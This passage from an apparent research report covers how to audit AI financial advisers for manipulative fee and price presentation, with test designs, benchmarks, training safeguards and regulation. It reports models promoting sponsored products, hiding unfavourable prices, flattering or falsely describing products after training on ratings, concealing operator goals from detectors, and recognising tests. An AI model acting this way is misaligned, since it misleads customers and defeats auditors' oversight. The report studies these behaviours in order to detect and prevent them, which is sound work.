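Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages, written as decimals, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. The result is √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 1,000 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 6-point gap is nearly three times as large. If the adviser ignored the share price, a gap at least that big would occur in about 0.6% of such tests.

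This calculation covers only one question about one company. The adviser might treat a bank and a biotech firm quite differently, so it is better to spread the runs over many scenarios. Zhang and colleagues used 240 scenarios in their test of success and failure wordings, and grouped the answers by scenario when they calculated the uncertainty.

The results also show that a test that counted only switches between "yes" and "no" would have missed nearly all the changes in advice. The effect also varied with the odds. Describing the chance of failure raised the models' risk ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale when success was 20% likely, but by a tenth of a point when it was 80% likely. A test of share prices or fees should therefore use several amounts.

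An adviser that does badly on this test is inconsistent but isn't necessarily exploiting anyone. It may still be easy for others to exploit. For example, if independent agents tended to prefer $50 shares, a company could split its shares to attract them.

### Switching which product pays

To find out whether an adviser's wording depends on who gains, a tester can change which product pays the operator and keep the other facts fixed. Suppose two funds, Alder and Birch, each charge 1% a year, and a customer with $50,000 asks about both. The tester tells the adviser in 400 runs that the operator earns a commission on Alder, and in another 400 that the commission is on Birch. The tester then counts how often the adviser gives Alder's fee only as a percentage in each set.

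Suppose the adviser quotes the fee as a percentage in 60% of 400 answers when Alder pays and 50% of 400 when Birch pays. The standard error of this 10-point gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A general preference for percentages cannot explain the gap either, because it would affect both sets of runs equally. The tester should then repeat the exercise with a $500 balance, where an adviser trying to make the fee look small would probably quote it as $5 rather than 1%.

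Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used a similar design for flights. They asked models to prioritize certain airlines, chosen at random in each trial so that a model's opinion of an airline would not affect the results. They also scored how the models described the flights. The models rarely lied about facts, but Grok 4.1 described the sponsored option in disproportionately positive terms 96% of the time. In 24% of cases according to the abstract, or 29% according to the introduction, Qwen 3 Next hid prices that would have made the sponsored option look bad. These measures cover presentation as well as recommendations, but not the choice between equivalent units.

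Another approach is to first establish what the adviser recommends when it has no commercial goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked each model 20 times to choose between two options and kept only the questions on which it had a clear preference. They then told the model to promote the option it had *not* preferred. Across 540 everyday decisions, some of them financial, nine open-source models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and 54.1% with one. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2.1% or less whatever its instructions, so not all models fail this kind of test.

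In that experiment the operator's goal always conflicted with the model's own advice. In practice, a bank's fund will sometimes be the best one available, and the adviser is then not at fault for recommending it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated test of shopping assistants, includes cases where the sponsored product is the best. It also examines a form of steering that a tester could easily miss, in which the assistant asks about the feature on which the sponsor's product does well. For example, a financial adviser promoting a fund with a low annual fee and a high exit charge might ask how much a customer cares about annual fees. The tester therefore needs to record the adviser's questions as well as its answers.

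Switching which product pays reveals only wording that depends on the information the adviser has about payment. A model that has learned from past sales to write "just $100" might write it whichever product pays. To catch that, the tester has to compare different versions of the model.

### Testing the effect on users

A randomised trial can show whether the wording matters to people. Each participant sees one of two answers that differ only in a unit or price, and then decides whether to invest, preferably with some real money at stake. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

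*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If 50% of people would invest after seeing one version and 55% after the other, each group needs about 1,560 people. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 per group. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 people in each group of their finance studies, which gives a roughly two-in-three chance of detecting the 5-point rise.

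Wording can change people's choices by helping them understand what they are choosing, so a difference in purchases does not prove exploitation. After participants decide, the researchers should ask them what the fund will cost in a year. If fewer people buy when the fee is in dollars, but more participants know the cost, the dollar figure has probably helped. If a percentage raises sales and more people get the cost wrong, the percentage is much more likely to be misleading them.

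If the format changes sales but not understanding, researchers could show a third group both formats together. The single format that produces choices closer to that group's is probably less misleading, though people who see both formats can still make mistakes.

### Comparing versions of a model

If a developer trains an adviser on users' ratings or purchases, the most direct check is to ask it the same questions before and after that training. The tester gives both versions identical instructions and counts how often each uses percentages, dollars, share counts or inflation-adjusted amounts. A small sample can be enough. In the earlier invented example, training raised the share of answers that stated a fee as a percentage from 50% to 73%. With 100 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference would be less than 7 points, so the 23-point change would be obvious.

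To show that users' feedback caused such a change, the developer also needs a control version, such as one trained on shuffled ratings.

The developer also has to keep earlier versions of the model available. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on GPT-4o and found that the model recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, although the original results implied about 71%. The most likely reason, according to the paper, was that OpenAI had updated the model under the same name. Without the earlier version, an outside tester cannot investigate a change like this.

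### Conversation and trading records

Tests with invented customers cannot show what an adviser has done to real ones, so an auditor may want the operator's records. Tannenbaum found that conversations alone are a poor substitute for records of what people bought. Conversations can also make users seem more responsive than they were. In five of the 23 that continued after the advice, the user had moved on to something else.

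A broker can link each conversation to the customer's trades, but its usual measures of success may still be misleading. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) illustrates this with travel agents. If a new AI assistant increases bookings, it may have found people better holidays or talked them into worse ones, and the sales figures would look the same. For funds, an auditor would also need to know what each customer paid and whether a cheaper equivalent was available.

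Even linked records can be hard to interpret, because customers who see fees in dollars may differ from those who see percentages. For example, cautious customers may ask more about costs and so get more dollar figures. But language models also vary their wording partly by chance. If thousands of customers ask nearly the same opening question, some will see "1%" and others "$500" for reasons unrelated to the customers themselves. Comparing what those customers buy would be almost as informative as a randomised trial, without requiring any change to the service.

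George and colleagues proposed detecting steering from users' behaviour alone. Their method fits a small neural network to each user's past choices and flags anyone whose reaction to unrewarded choices has drifted outside the normal range. Trading records are much messier than the two-choice games they studied, and a fall in the market could change thousands of people's behaviour even if no adviser was steering them.

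### How tests go wrong

*The two descriptions may not be equivalent.* *Framing Matters* (2026) criticises existing work on language models for confusing framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. This mistake is easy to make in finance. A fee of 1% a year equals $500 a year only while the balance stays at $50,000. Telling the adviser that a company has just split its shares also adds information, because companies tend to split their shares after the price has risen. The tester should mention the split in both descriptions or in neither.

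Zhang and colleagues had two people check every scenario for differences in the facts or hints about severity, and rewrote those that failed. But even their "neutral" wording gave only the chance of success, so they treated comparisons with it as secondary. Neutral wording is also difficult to find in financial tests, because every fee has to appear in some unit.

*A wording may affect only a few customers.* Suppose it raises purchases from 50% to 70% among one customer in ten and has no effect on the rest. The average rise is only two percentage points, so a trial would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it. If researchers could identify the susceptible customers in advance, they would need only about 90 of them per group.

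An adviser that targets such people could pass a test that used only ordinary customers, so testers need to vary who the customer appears to be. In *Just Ask for a Table*, raising the commission on a flight from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendation rate for that flight by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by 78 to 80 points. A tester who varied only the commission and made every traveller poor would have seen few sponsored recommendations and might have thought the model safe.

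Jiang and colleagues changed a single sentence, so that the customer said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. They measured the difference like this:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, for customers short of money) − (the same difference for other customers)

The rate is the share of replies that used the customer's finances as a reason to take the promoted option. For the open-source models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points when the goal was stated openly. For GPT-5.4 mini it was −6.7 points, because that model was less inclined to use the goal against customers who were short of money. The same formula would work for fee formats if the rate were the share of answers that give only the unit that makes the fee look smaller.

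*The tester may make too many comparisons.* An auditor might try 20 combinations of product, unit and customer. Even if the adviser had no bias, there would be a 64% chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons were independent. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and require a result that chance would produce only 0.25% of the time. The invented 6-point gap in share recommendations, which chance would produce 0.6% of the time, would no longer count as significant. Akbulut and colleagues corrected for the eight main tests they ran in each subject area. A tester can also use a first round to find suspicious patterns and a second round, with new questions, to confirm them.

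*Simulated users may not behave like people.* Liu's *TourMart* uses language models as travellers and compares how often they accept a holiday after reading a sales message versus a plain factual description. Across 143 pairs of messages, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points for one simulated traveller and 3.5 for another. Liu chose cases where a small push could change the decision, so the effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller. The factual description contained no sales language, so some of the difference may have come from livelier writing rather than the commission. Liu acknowledged that it is not known whether real travellers would react the same way.

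Simulated users can also change how the adviser behaves. In Akbulut and colleagues' conversations about public policy, models with a hidden goal used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real people, whether or not they had instructions to manipulate. A firm that tested only on simulated users would have overestimated the problem here, but might underestimate it in other cases.

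*An AI judge may score the answers inaccurately.* Researchers often ask another language model to decide whether an answer is manipulative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, three judges scored the same 1,000 replies and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. They agreed even less about whether a reply had concealed a price, with pairs of judges scoring between 0.19 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Technical errors can distort the results even more. One judge's output limit was initially too low for it to finish its answers, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the team had expected about 65%.

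Nominal presentation is easier to score than manipulation in general. A short program can find most percentages, dollar amounts and share counts in an answer, and a person can check a sample to confirm that each figure belongs to the right product. Words such as "just" or "only" before a price are almost as easy to count.

*The model may recognise the test.* *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that a framing effect in the model gpt-oss-120B depended on whether the prompt named the effect. The effect was also larger in an unfamiliar scenario than in the classic one, though this finding rests on a single pair of scenarios. These results are another reason to use invented funds instead of the well-known examples from money-illusion research.

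### What existing benchmarks cover

Several published benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measure manipulative design by AI systems. The best known is DarkBench, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, named after "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into doing something they did not intend. It has 660 prompts in six categories:

- favouring the developer's own products
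- encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend
- sycophancy
- claiming to be human or to have human qualities
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewriting it

Three AI judges examined 9,240 replies from 14 models and found dark patterns in 48% of them on average. The rate ranged from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so these rates do not apply to everyday use. One judge, Google's Gemini, rated Gemini models as less biased towards Google than the other judges did.

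DarkBench has no category for prices, units or inflation. The closest category, sneaking, requires a change of meaning. Rewriting "$500 a year" as "1% of your $50,000 balance a year" preserves the meaning, so an adviser could consistently choose units that make a product look better and still get a perfect score.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) objected that DarkBench relies on an AI judge and does not measure whether users notice the patterns or how they interpret them. They showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies, and people often took the subtler tactics for ordinary chatbot behaviour. The sample is small, but the objection is good because an AI judge's rating of a reply cannot show how users will respond to it.

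Newer benchmarks only partly fill these gaps. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) offers 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with safe and unsafe responses side by side. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes ImpactBench, which assesses how a model's replies affect people, but uses simulated people in conversations of several turns.

*CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI agents that shop for their users, probably comes closest to testing nominal presentation. Its search results show the true price of a product's basic version, but the version the customer asked for may cost more, and that price appears only on the product's own page. The simulated shop also uses discount percentages and reference prices. A fund that advertised a low management fee and listed its other charges further down would create much the same trap.

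*CAVEAT* measures whether an AI agent is swayed by how a shop presents its products, so it helps test the hope that independent agents will protect people. Early results are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, chose the best product every time in a plain shop, but only 63.3% of the time when the shop put its preferred products in sponsored slots near the top. The benchmark does not measure whether an adviser would use similar tactics when presenting prices to a customer.

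No published benchmark appears to test whether an adviser switches between equivalent units depending on who gains. Researchers could build one from existing methods by combining checked pairs of descriptions, like those of Zhang and colleagues, with the random sponsorship of Wu and colleagues, and using Jiang and colleagues' replies without a goal as the baseline.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

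How much an auditor can find out depends on how much the developer and the operator will share.

| Access | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| The public chatbot | Whether equivalent facts get the same advice, and whether the adviser describes the operator's products differently from rivals' |
| The model, with control of its instructions | Whether switching the payment changes the wording |
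| The operator's real instructions and commissions | Whether the deployed adviser's wording follows actual payments |
| Earlier versions and training rewards | Whether training on feedback changed the wording |
| Linked conversations and trades, or permission to run trials | Whether the wording changes what customers do |

Many researchers test models through an API, which lets their software send questions directly to the model. This makes it easy to ask thousands of questions, but the public chatbot may have different instructions, extra tools or access to the user's history. For this reason, Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions behind commercial chatbots. An auditor should at least repeat some questions in the product that customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compares the public interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini with their APIs, using 117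 real shopping queries.

Reading conversations can reveal some forms of pressure. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise replies that used a customer's distress or lack of money to push a product. It was right 79% of the time when it saw only the reply and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. General-purpose AI judges averaged no more than 62%.

It was much harder to tell whether the operator had set a goal. The researchers measured how often the software gave a higher score to a reply written with a goal than to one written without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the model was told to hide its goal, the software was right 61% of the time on open-source models and 53% on commercial ones. Two people classified 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 such replies correctly. Training the software on a mix of replies, including some from models told to hide their goal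 in the same way, raised its accuracy on the commercial models to 84%. But an auditor may not have examples of the style of concealment a particular operator uses.

The software did worst, at 48%, when the model promoted its goal by giving only plain facts. Choosing a flattering unit is a very similar tactic, and an auditor is unlikely to recognise it from a single answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* warns that a sponsor could pay for an answer to favour a whole category of product, which leaves no product name to label. For example, a fund company might benefit from answers that praised dividend-paying shares in general. An auditor who knew about the payment could compare hundreds of answers from before and after it began, but one who saw only the conversations would not know which answers to compare.

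Access to data from the largest chatbots may improve. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Such services must have independent audits every year and let approved researchers request certain data. The designation does not cover a bank's own assistant. It also may not reveal what ChatGPT's users buy, since someone can ask ChatGPT about a fund and then invest through a separate broker. An auditor might need cooperation from both OpenAI and the broker to match the conversation to the trade.

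Those records are also highly sensitive. The firm could run the auditor's program on its own computers and hand over only the totals, such as how many customers saw each fee format and how many of them invested. The auditor would still need a way to check that the firm had included all the relevant conversations.

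## Safeguards in training, display and law

If tests show that an adviser picks whichever fee format sells best, its developer can change the reward used to train it, its operator can make it show figures in a fixed format, and a regulator can require either. Nobody appears to have tried any of these safeguards on a working AI adviser and measured whether the adviser stopped exploiting presentation effects. Most of the evidence comes from simulated shopping, tests on language models and older research on how people read costs.

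### Keeping ratings out of the reward

The simplest change in training is to stop rewarding a model for how users react to its financial answers. A developer can exclude conversations about money from the ratings it trains on and instead score the answers on whether the figures are right, whether the full cost appears and whether readers can say afterwards what they would pay. If "1%" and "$500 a year" earn the same reward, training will not favour either wording. If readers understand the dollar figure better, training will favour dollars, which is probably what a saver would want.

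OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 is a good reason to do this. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that adding safety examples or filtering out harmful conversations is not an adequate substitute.

But what a model learns from ratings on other subjects may carry over into its financial answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on how pleased simulated customers were straight after a conversation about shopping. On general tests unrelated to shopping, it then did worse than before on sycophancy and privacy. The changes were small, but they suggest that a model could learn to describe costs cheerfully from ratings of laptop advice and then do the same with pension funds.

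A firm that excludes ratings from training can still select for much the same behaviour if it tests several versions of the adviser and releases the one that brings customers back most often. The exclusion therefore has to cover the choice between versions too. A developer can still read complaints and low ratings to find confusing answers, as long as it does not turn them into a score for the model to maximise.

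### Asking for ratings after the outcome

A developer could also keep using users' ratings but collect them after users know how their purchases turned out. Shoppers who rate advice at the end of a conversation are partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Liang and colleagues argued that this rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. Encouraging too much optimism is much less likely to earn a good rating from shoppers who already know the outcome.

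Waiting for real outcomes takes time, so Liang and colleagues simulated them:

1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. Another language model works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed.
3. An evaluator, also a language model, learns the outcome and says which of two conversations served the shopper better.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on those judgements.

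The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper about the product. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot cannot improve its rating by changing the simulation.

The simulated shop offered three products at a time. The chatbot could see all their features but the shopper could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8. When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose while their average score fell below zero. In one conversation the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When it trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and scores both rose.

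Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product with a particular feature. Participants asked the chatbot about it, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature and could return it, and everyone rated the service again.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
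|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A firm that saw only the first row would have had no reason to think one chatbot was costing its customers far more than the other.

This is the strongest trial of these training safeguards, although it used small models, prewritten replies and imaginary purchases. Its participants tested the chatbots but did not supply the ratings used in training. The trial also dealt largely with false or missing product information, which becomes very clear once a buyer sees how a purchase turns out. An accurate but flattering description of a fee is harder to detect this way, because savers may never connect a disappointing pension with the words "just 1%".

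Financial outcomes also depend on luck. A low-fee fund can lose money in a crash, and its owner may then give good advice a bad rating. A simulation can avoid this by assuming the same market growth for every fund. If $50,000 grows 4% a year after inflation and before fees, then after 20 years a fund that charges 1% leaves about $90,000 in today's money, and one that charges 0.5% leaves about $99,000. An evaluator who sees both totals can tell that the higher fee cost about $9,000.

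The developer should show the evaluator those outcomes in real terms, because evaluators can suffer from money illusion too. The evaluator should also see what would have happened under the options the saver rejected. In the shopping trial, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not learn that they had missed a suitable product. Choosing a pension is a long, complicated decision, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that such decisions would need more elaborate simulations.

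### Penalising different advice for the same facts

Developers can also train a model to give the same advice when someone presents the same facts differently. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

training score = average reward − λ × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the adviser recommends a fund when the user gives its fee as "1%", and *p*₂ is the probability when the user gives it as "$500 a year" on the same $50,000. λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty.

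In an invented example, users who quote the fee as "1%" like hearing that they should buy the fund, and users who quote it as "$500 a year" like hearing that they should avoid it. The adviser can therefore raise its approval by treating the two groups differently. If *d* is the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₂, suppose this adds 0.05 × *d* to the average reward. The adviser then does best at the gap that maximises:

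0.05*d* − λ*d*²

The answer is *d* = 0.025 ÷ λ. At λ = 0.1, the adviser would be 25 percentage points more likely to recommend the fund to people who gave the fee as a percentage. The gap would be 5 points at λ = 0.5 and half a point at λ = 5.

The squared penalty never fully closes the gap, because it is almost zero when the gap is tiny. If the developer penalised λ × *d* instead, any λ above 0.05 would close the gap, since the penalty on each extra point would exceed the gain from it.

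The developer also needs a good estimate of the gap. With only ten answers to each description, and recommendations in about half of them, chance alone would produce an average squared gap of about 0.05. A real gap of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025. Using many more answers, or calculating the probabilities directly from the model where possible, gives a better estimate.

Some evidence from outside finance suggests that training for consistency works. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason the same way whether or not a question contained a misleading cue, such as the user's own guess. This cut biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with the same kind of cue, and by an average of 37% for other kinds. Such training might therefore give some protection against presentation effects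 that the developer had not thought to include, but the model was already old and the cues did not involve units or inflation.

An adviser can be consistent and still give bad advice. For example, one that always recommends the bank's most expensive fund receives no training penalty for inconsistency.

The penalty also covers only how the adviser reacts to descriptions, not which descriptions it writes. To cover the adviser's own descriptions, the developer can use the test that switches which product pays the commission. *p*₁ becomes the probability that the adviser quotes Alder's fee only as a percentage when Alder pays the commission, and *p*₂ the probability that it does so when Birch pays. This would discourage wording that depends on the commission, but it would not discourage an adviser from writing "just $100" about every share, whoever paid.

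### Fixing the format

To prevent that, an operator can limit how its adviser shows figures, without retraining the model. Four rules would deal with most of the effects in this field:

- State returns both before and after inflation.
- State costs as a percentage and as an amount of money on the customer's own balance.
- Show a holding by its total value, and give the number of shares only if the customer asks.
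- Let customers invest any amount of money, including enough for only part of a share.

This is an invented answer about a fund in which every statement is true:

> The Alder Fund has grown 48% over the past ten years, and it charges just 1% a year. Shares cost only $12, so your $6,000 would buy 500 of them.

If prices rose 34% over the same ten years, the adviser could write:

> After fees, the Alder Fund grew 48% over the past ten years, or about 10% after inflation, which is roughly 1% a year. It charges 1% a year, or about $60 in the first year on $6,000. You can invest any amount, and the price of one share does not show whether the fund is good value.

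The second answer is longer, but a customer can no longer mistake ten years of inflation for growth. The model can leave blanks for the figures and ordinary software can fill in both formats, so an operator need not rely on the model to follow the rules.

Older research gives some support for showing costs as amounts of money. In *Financial Literacy, Information, and Demand Elasticity* (2008), Hastings and Tejeda-Ashton showed Mexican workers pension fund fees in either pesos or percentages. Seeing pesos led workers with less financial knowledge to focus more on fees. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Bertrand and Morse ran a field trial in which showing a US payday lender's customers how fees added up in dollars over several months reduced later borrowing by about a tenth. The trial measured real borrowing, but some customers may have learned something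 new, so the effect may not have come from presentation alone.

In the investment experiment, hiding share counts had a larger effect than allowing fractional purchases. Annual statements for many UK pensions already account for inflation by projecting savings in today's money. No published trial appears to have tested whether people choose better when an AI adviser gives both nominal and real values.

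The rules also need fixed assumptions. A pension of $500,000 in thirty years is worth about $276,000 in today's money if inflation averages 2%, but $154,000 if it averages 4%. A firm that chose the inflation rate could still make its pension look much better. It could also write "only $60" instead of "$60", so checks should cover the wording as well as the figures.

### When more figures make things worse

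A fixed format cannot be neutral, since one figure has to come first and someone has to decide which costs to include. But it prevents the firm from choosing a different format for each product or customer.

A standard can still favour one kind of product over another. Funds charge a visible fee, but a bank can make its money on a savings account by paying less interest than it earns from lending. If an adviser shows fund fees in dollars and says that the savings account costs nothing, some people will keep money in an account that pays little interest. To avoid this, the adviser would also have to show what those people could earn elsewhere.

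Extra figures can also mislead people. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested this for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They showed mortgage offers to more than 500 recent borrowers. A notice of what the lender paid the broker led many of those who saw it to choose a more expensive loan, because they tended to avoid the broker's loan even when it was cheaper.

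The notice gave people a true and relevant figure, but some of them would have been better off without it, which is a strong objection to simply listing everything. An adviser could instead begin with the total cost for that customer and break it down if asked. This works better in a conversation than on a printed form. However, whatever comes first will have the most influence, so the operator should check that customers can state the cost correctly after reading the answer.

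### An agent that puts offers in the same units

A customer's own agent could convert offers into comparable amounts even if the firms making them refused to follow a standard. For example, one bank might advertise a savings account at "4.5%", which falls to 3% after three months, while another pays 3.6% all year. On $10,000, the first would pay about $338 over the year and the second $360. The agent would show both amounts, adjust them for inflation and leave out the advertised rate unless the customer wanted it.

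There is encouraging evidence that models give steadier advice when they see both forms of a probability, and asking for a table has also worked. But sponsored listings have swayed shopping agents' choices, so an agent needs protection from sellers as well as good arithmetic. Where possible, it should take its figures from verified product data rather than from a seller's page or chatbot.

Somebody also has to pay for the agent. If it cost $5 a month and found its user an account paying half a percentage point more, someone with $50,000 would earn an extra $250 a year for $60 in fees. Someone with $5,000 would earn only $25 more and lose $35 overall. People with small savings would have more reason to use a free agent, which might earn its money from the firms it compares.

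Mills mentioned subscriptions, referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing as ways such services might develop. If a bank pays an agent $50 for each new account, the agent has the same incentive to steer customers as the bank's own adviser. Mills also expected control of the customer's AI interface to become a major source of market power.

One of Mills's seven recommendations was a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. It could restate offers without taking commission, which would help people who cannot justify a subscription. The service would still need funding and regular testing, and a mistake in its calculations could affect many people at once.

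Banks would also adapt to whatever agents measured, so a common unit protects people only as long as it includes the costs that firms have an incentive to shift outside it. If most agents ranked savings accounts by interest in the first year, a bank could pay a good rate for twelve months and then cut it. Mills pointed out that if enough people delegated their finances, agents could move money continuously, which might change how firms price savings and insurance.

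### Laws on costs and manipulation

EU law includes something close to a display standard. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm must state the total costs and charges of an investment both as an amount of money and as a percentage. It must also illustrate how costs reduce returns. In 2023 the European Commission proposed standard terms and formats for these disclosures.

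A bank could not meet the MiFID II requirement by stating a fund's fee only as "1%". But the requirement does not cover ordinary savings accounts or oblige firms to adjust returns for inflation. It also does not stop an adviser from emphasising "just 1%" in conversation before the customer sees the full disclosure, although the separate duty to be fair, clear and not misleading would still apply.

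An EU directive also covers financial contracts sold at a distance, for example through an app. Since June 2026, EU countries have had to stop sellers from designing online interfaces that deceive or manipulate customers, or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The directive's examples include giving some choices more prominence, asking repeatedly for a decision and making it hard to cancel. Customers dealing with a chatbot can also ask for a human before they sign. The examples don't include stating a fee in a unit that makes it look small, although the general wording may be broad enough to cover it.

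Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, covers general-purpose chatbots as well as financial firms. Its main ban on manipulation has several conditions:

1. The system uses techniques that people are not conscious of, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
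3. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Another part of the article bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. This ban could matter if an adviser used different wording for people short of money. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

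The Act's introductory text says that significant harm can be financial and that a company need not have intended it. This makes the Act easier to apply to a model that learned its wording from a reward. But the text also says that ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The hardest condition to meet is probably the size of the harm. In the earlier example of a bank promoting a costlier fund, each customer lost only $50 a year, which a court might not call significant. A lawyer could reply that Article 5 also mentions harm to groups and that $50 a year adds up over a working life, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

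In the United States, the SEC withdrew its proposal on predictive data analytics in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future rule would need a new proposal. Existing duties to investors remain. The FTC can also act against deceptive practices by many other companies. Under its policy, a true statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important. The FTC therefore has some power over a chatbot company, but it would have to show that stating a correct fee in an unhelpful unit was misleading.

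The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, fits the problem better than any of these. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to give them information they are likely to understand and can use to make decisions. The FCA's guidance lists exploiting customers' behavioural biases to create demand for a product as an example of failing to act in good faith. A bank that chose fee formats because customers misread them would find it very hard to defend itself under that standard.

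Proving it would be harder. Mills warned that outcomes become harder to compare as firms personalise decisions, and that a single check before release is often inadequate for models that change, so a firm would have to keep testing its adviser in use. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA has published examples of good practice, such as checking results for different groups of customers. The examples add no new requirements, but the regulator says that firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others, so a bank is responsible for its adviser's wording even if another company trained the model.

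### The gap for general-purpose chatbots

The Consumer Duty applies to firms that the FCA regulates, and UK law regulates firms according to what they do. Banks and technology companies alike need permission to give regulated investment advice as a business. The FCA considers that people who use general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. ChatGPT could therefore describe a fund in almost the same words as a bank's adviser without OpenAI owing the user the same duty as the bank.

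In July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months. The review would examine how people use general-purpose tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and when a conversation turns into advice or a financial promotion. The FCA could then leave the boundary alone, change its guidance or ask the government to change the law. Mills was particularly concerned that paid placement and similar arrangements could become established outside the rules before anyone supervised them.

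The FCA responded publicly in October. In the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026), the regulator's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". EconoTimes reported that the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work but had set no deadline for the disclaimers. Professional Adviser's report on the speech, *FCA* (2026), quoted Rusu as saying the answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear". Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out pushing for new legislation.

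Disclaimers could correct the widespread belief that AI-generated financial information is regulated. They are less likely to stop steering, because labels had little effect in the book experiment. A warning that a chatbot "may make mistakes" is especially unhelpful when a fee is stated correctly but in a unit that makes it look small.

Rusu also said that reports of major incidents should include serious AI failures and near misses. This reporting would help when an adviser suddenly invents products or makes unauthorised trades, but a gradual change in how often the adviser uses percentages would probably never qualify as an incident.

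The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents that act for customers, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Knowing whom an agent represents would make it easier to establish who was responsible for a bad purchase, but it would not show whether the agent had compared the fees fairly.

### New rules or existing ones

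The main argument for relying on existing rules is that broad duties can cover tactics that nobody thought to list. If a regulator banned advisers from stating fees only as percentages, a firm could instead compare the fee to the price of a daily coffee. The Consumer Duty covers both tactics without naming them. According to Mondaq's *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (July 2025), the FCA believed that its own processes were too slow to keep up with AI and that avoiding new rules would let it respond more quickly. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech by the FCA's chief executive (Rathi, 2026), also stressed that AI was developing much faster than traditional regulation.

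Detailed rules could also do harm. The mortgage experiment shows that a reasonable disclosure can lead people to the wrong product, and nobody has yet measured how much presentation effects in AI advice cost customers. It makes sense to test a format before requiring every firm to use it.

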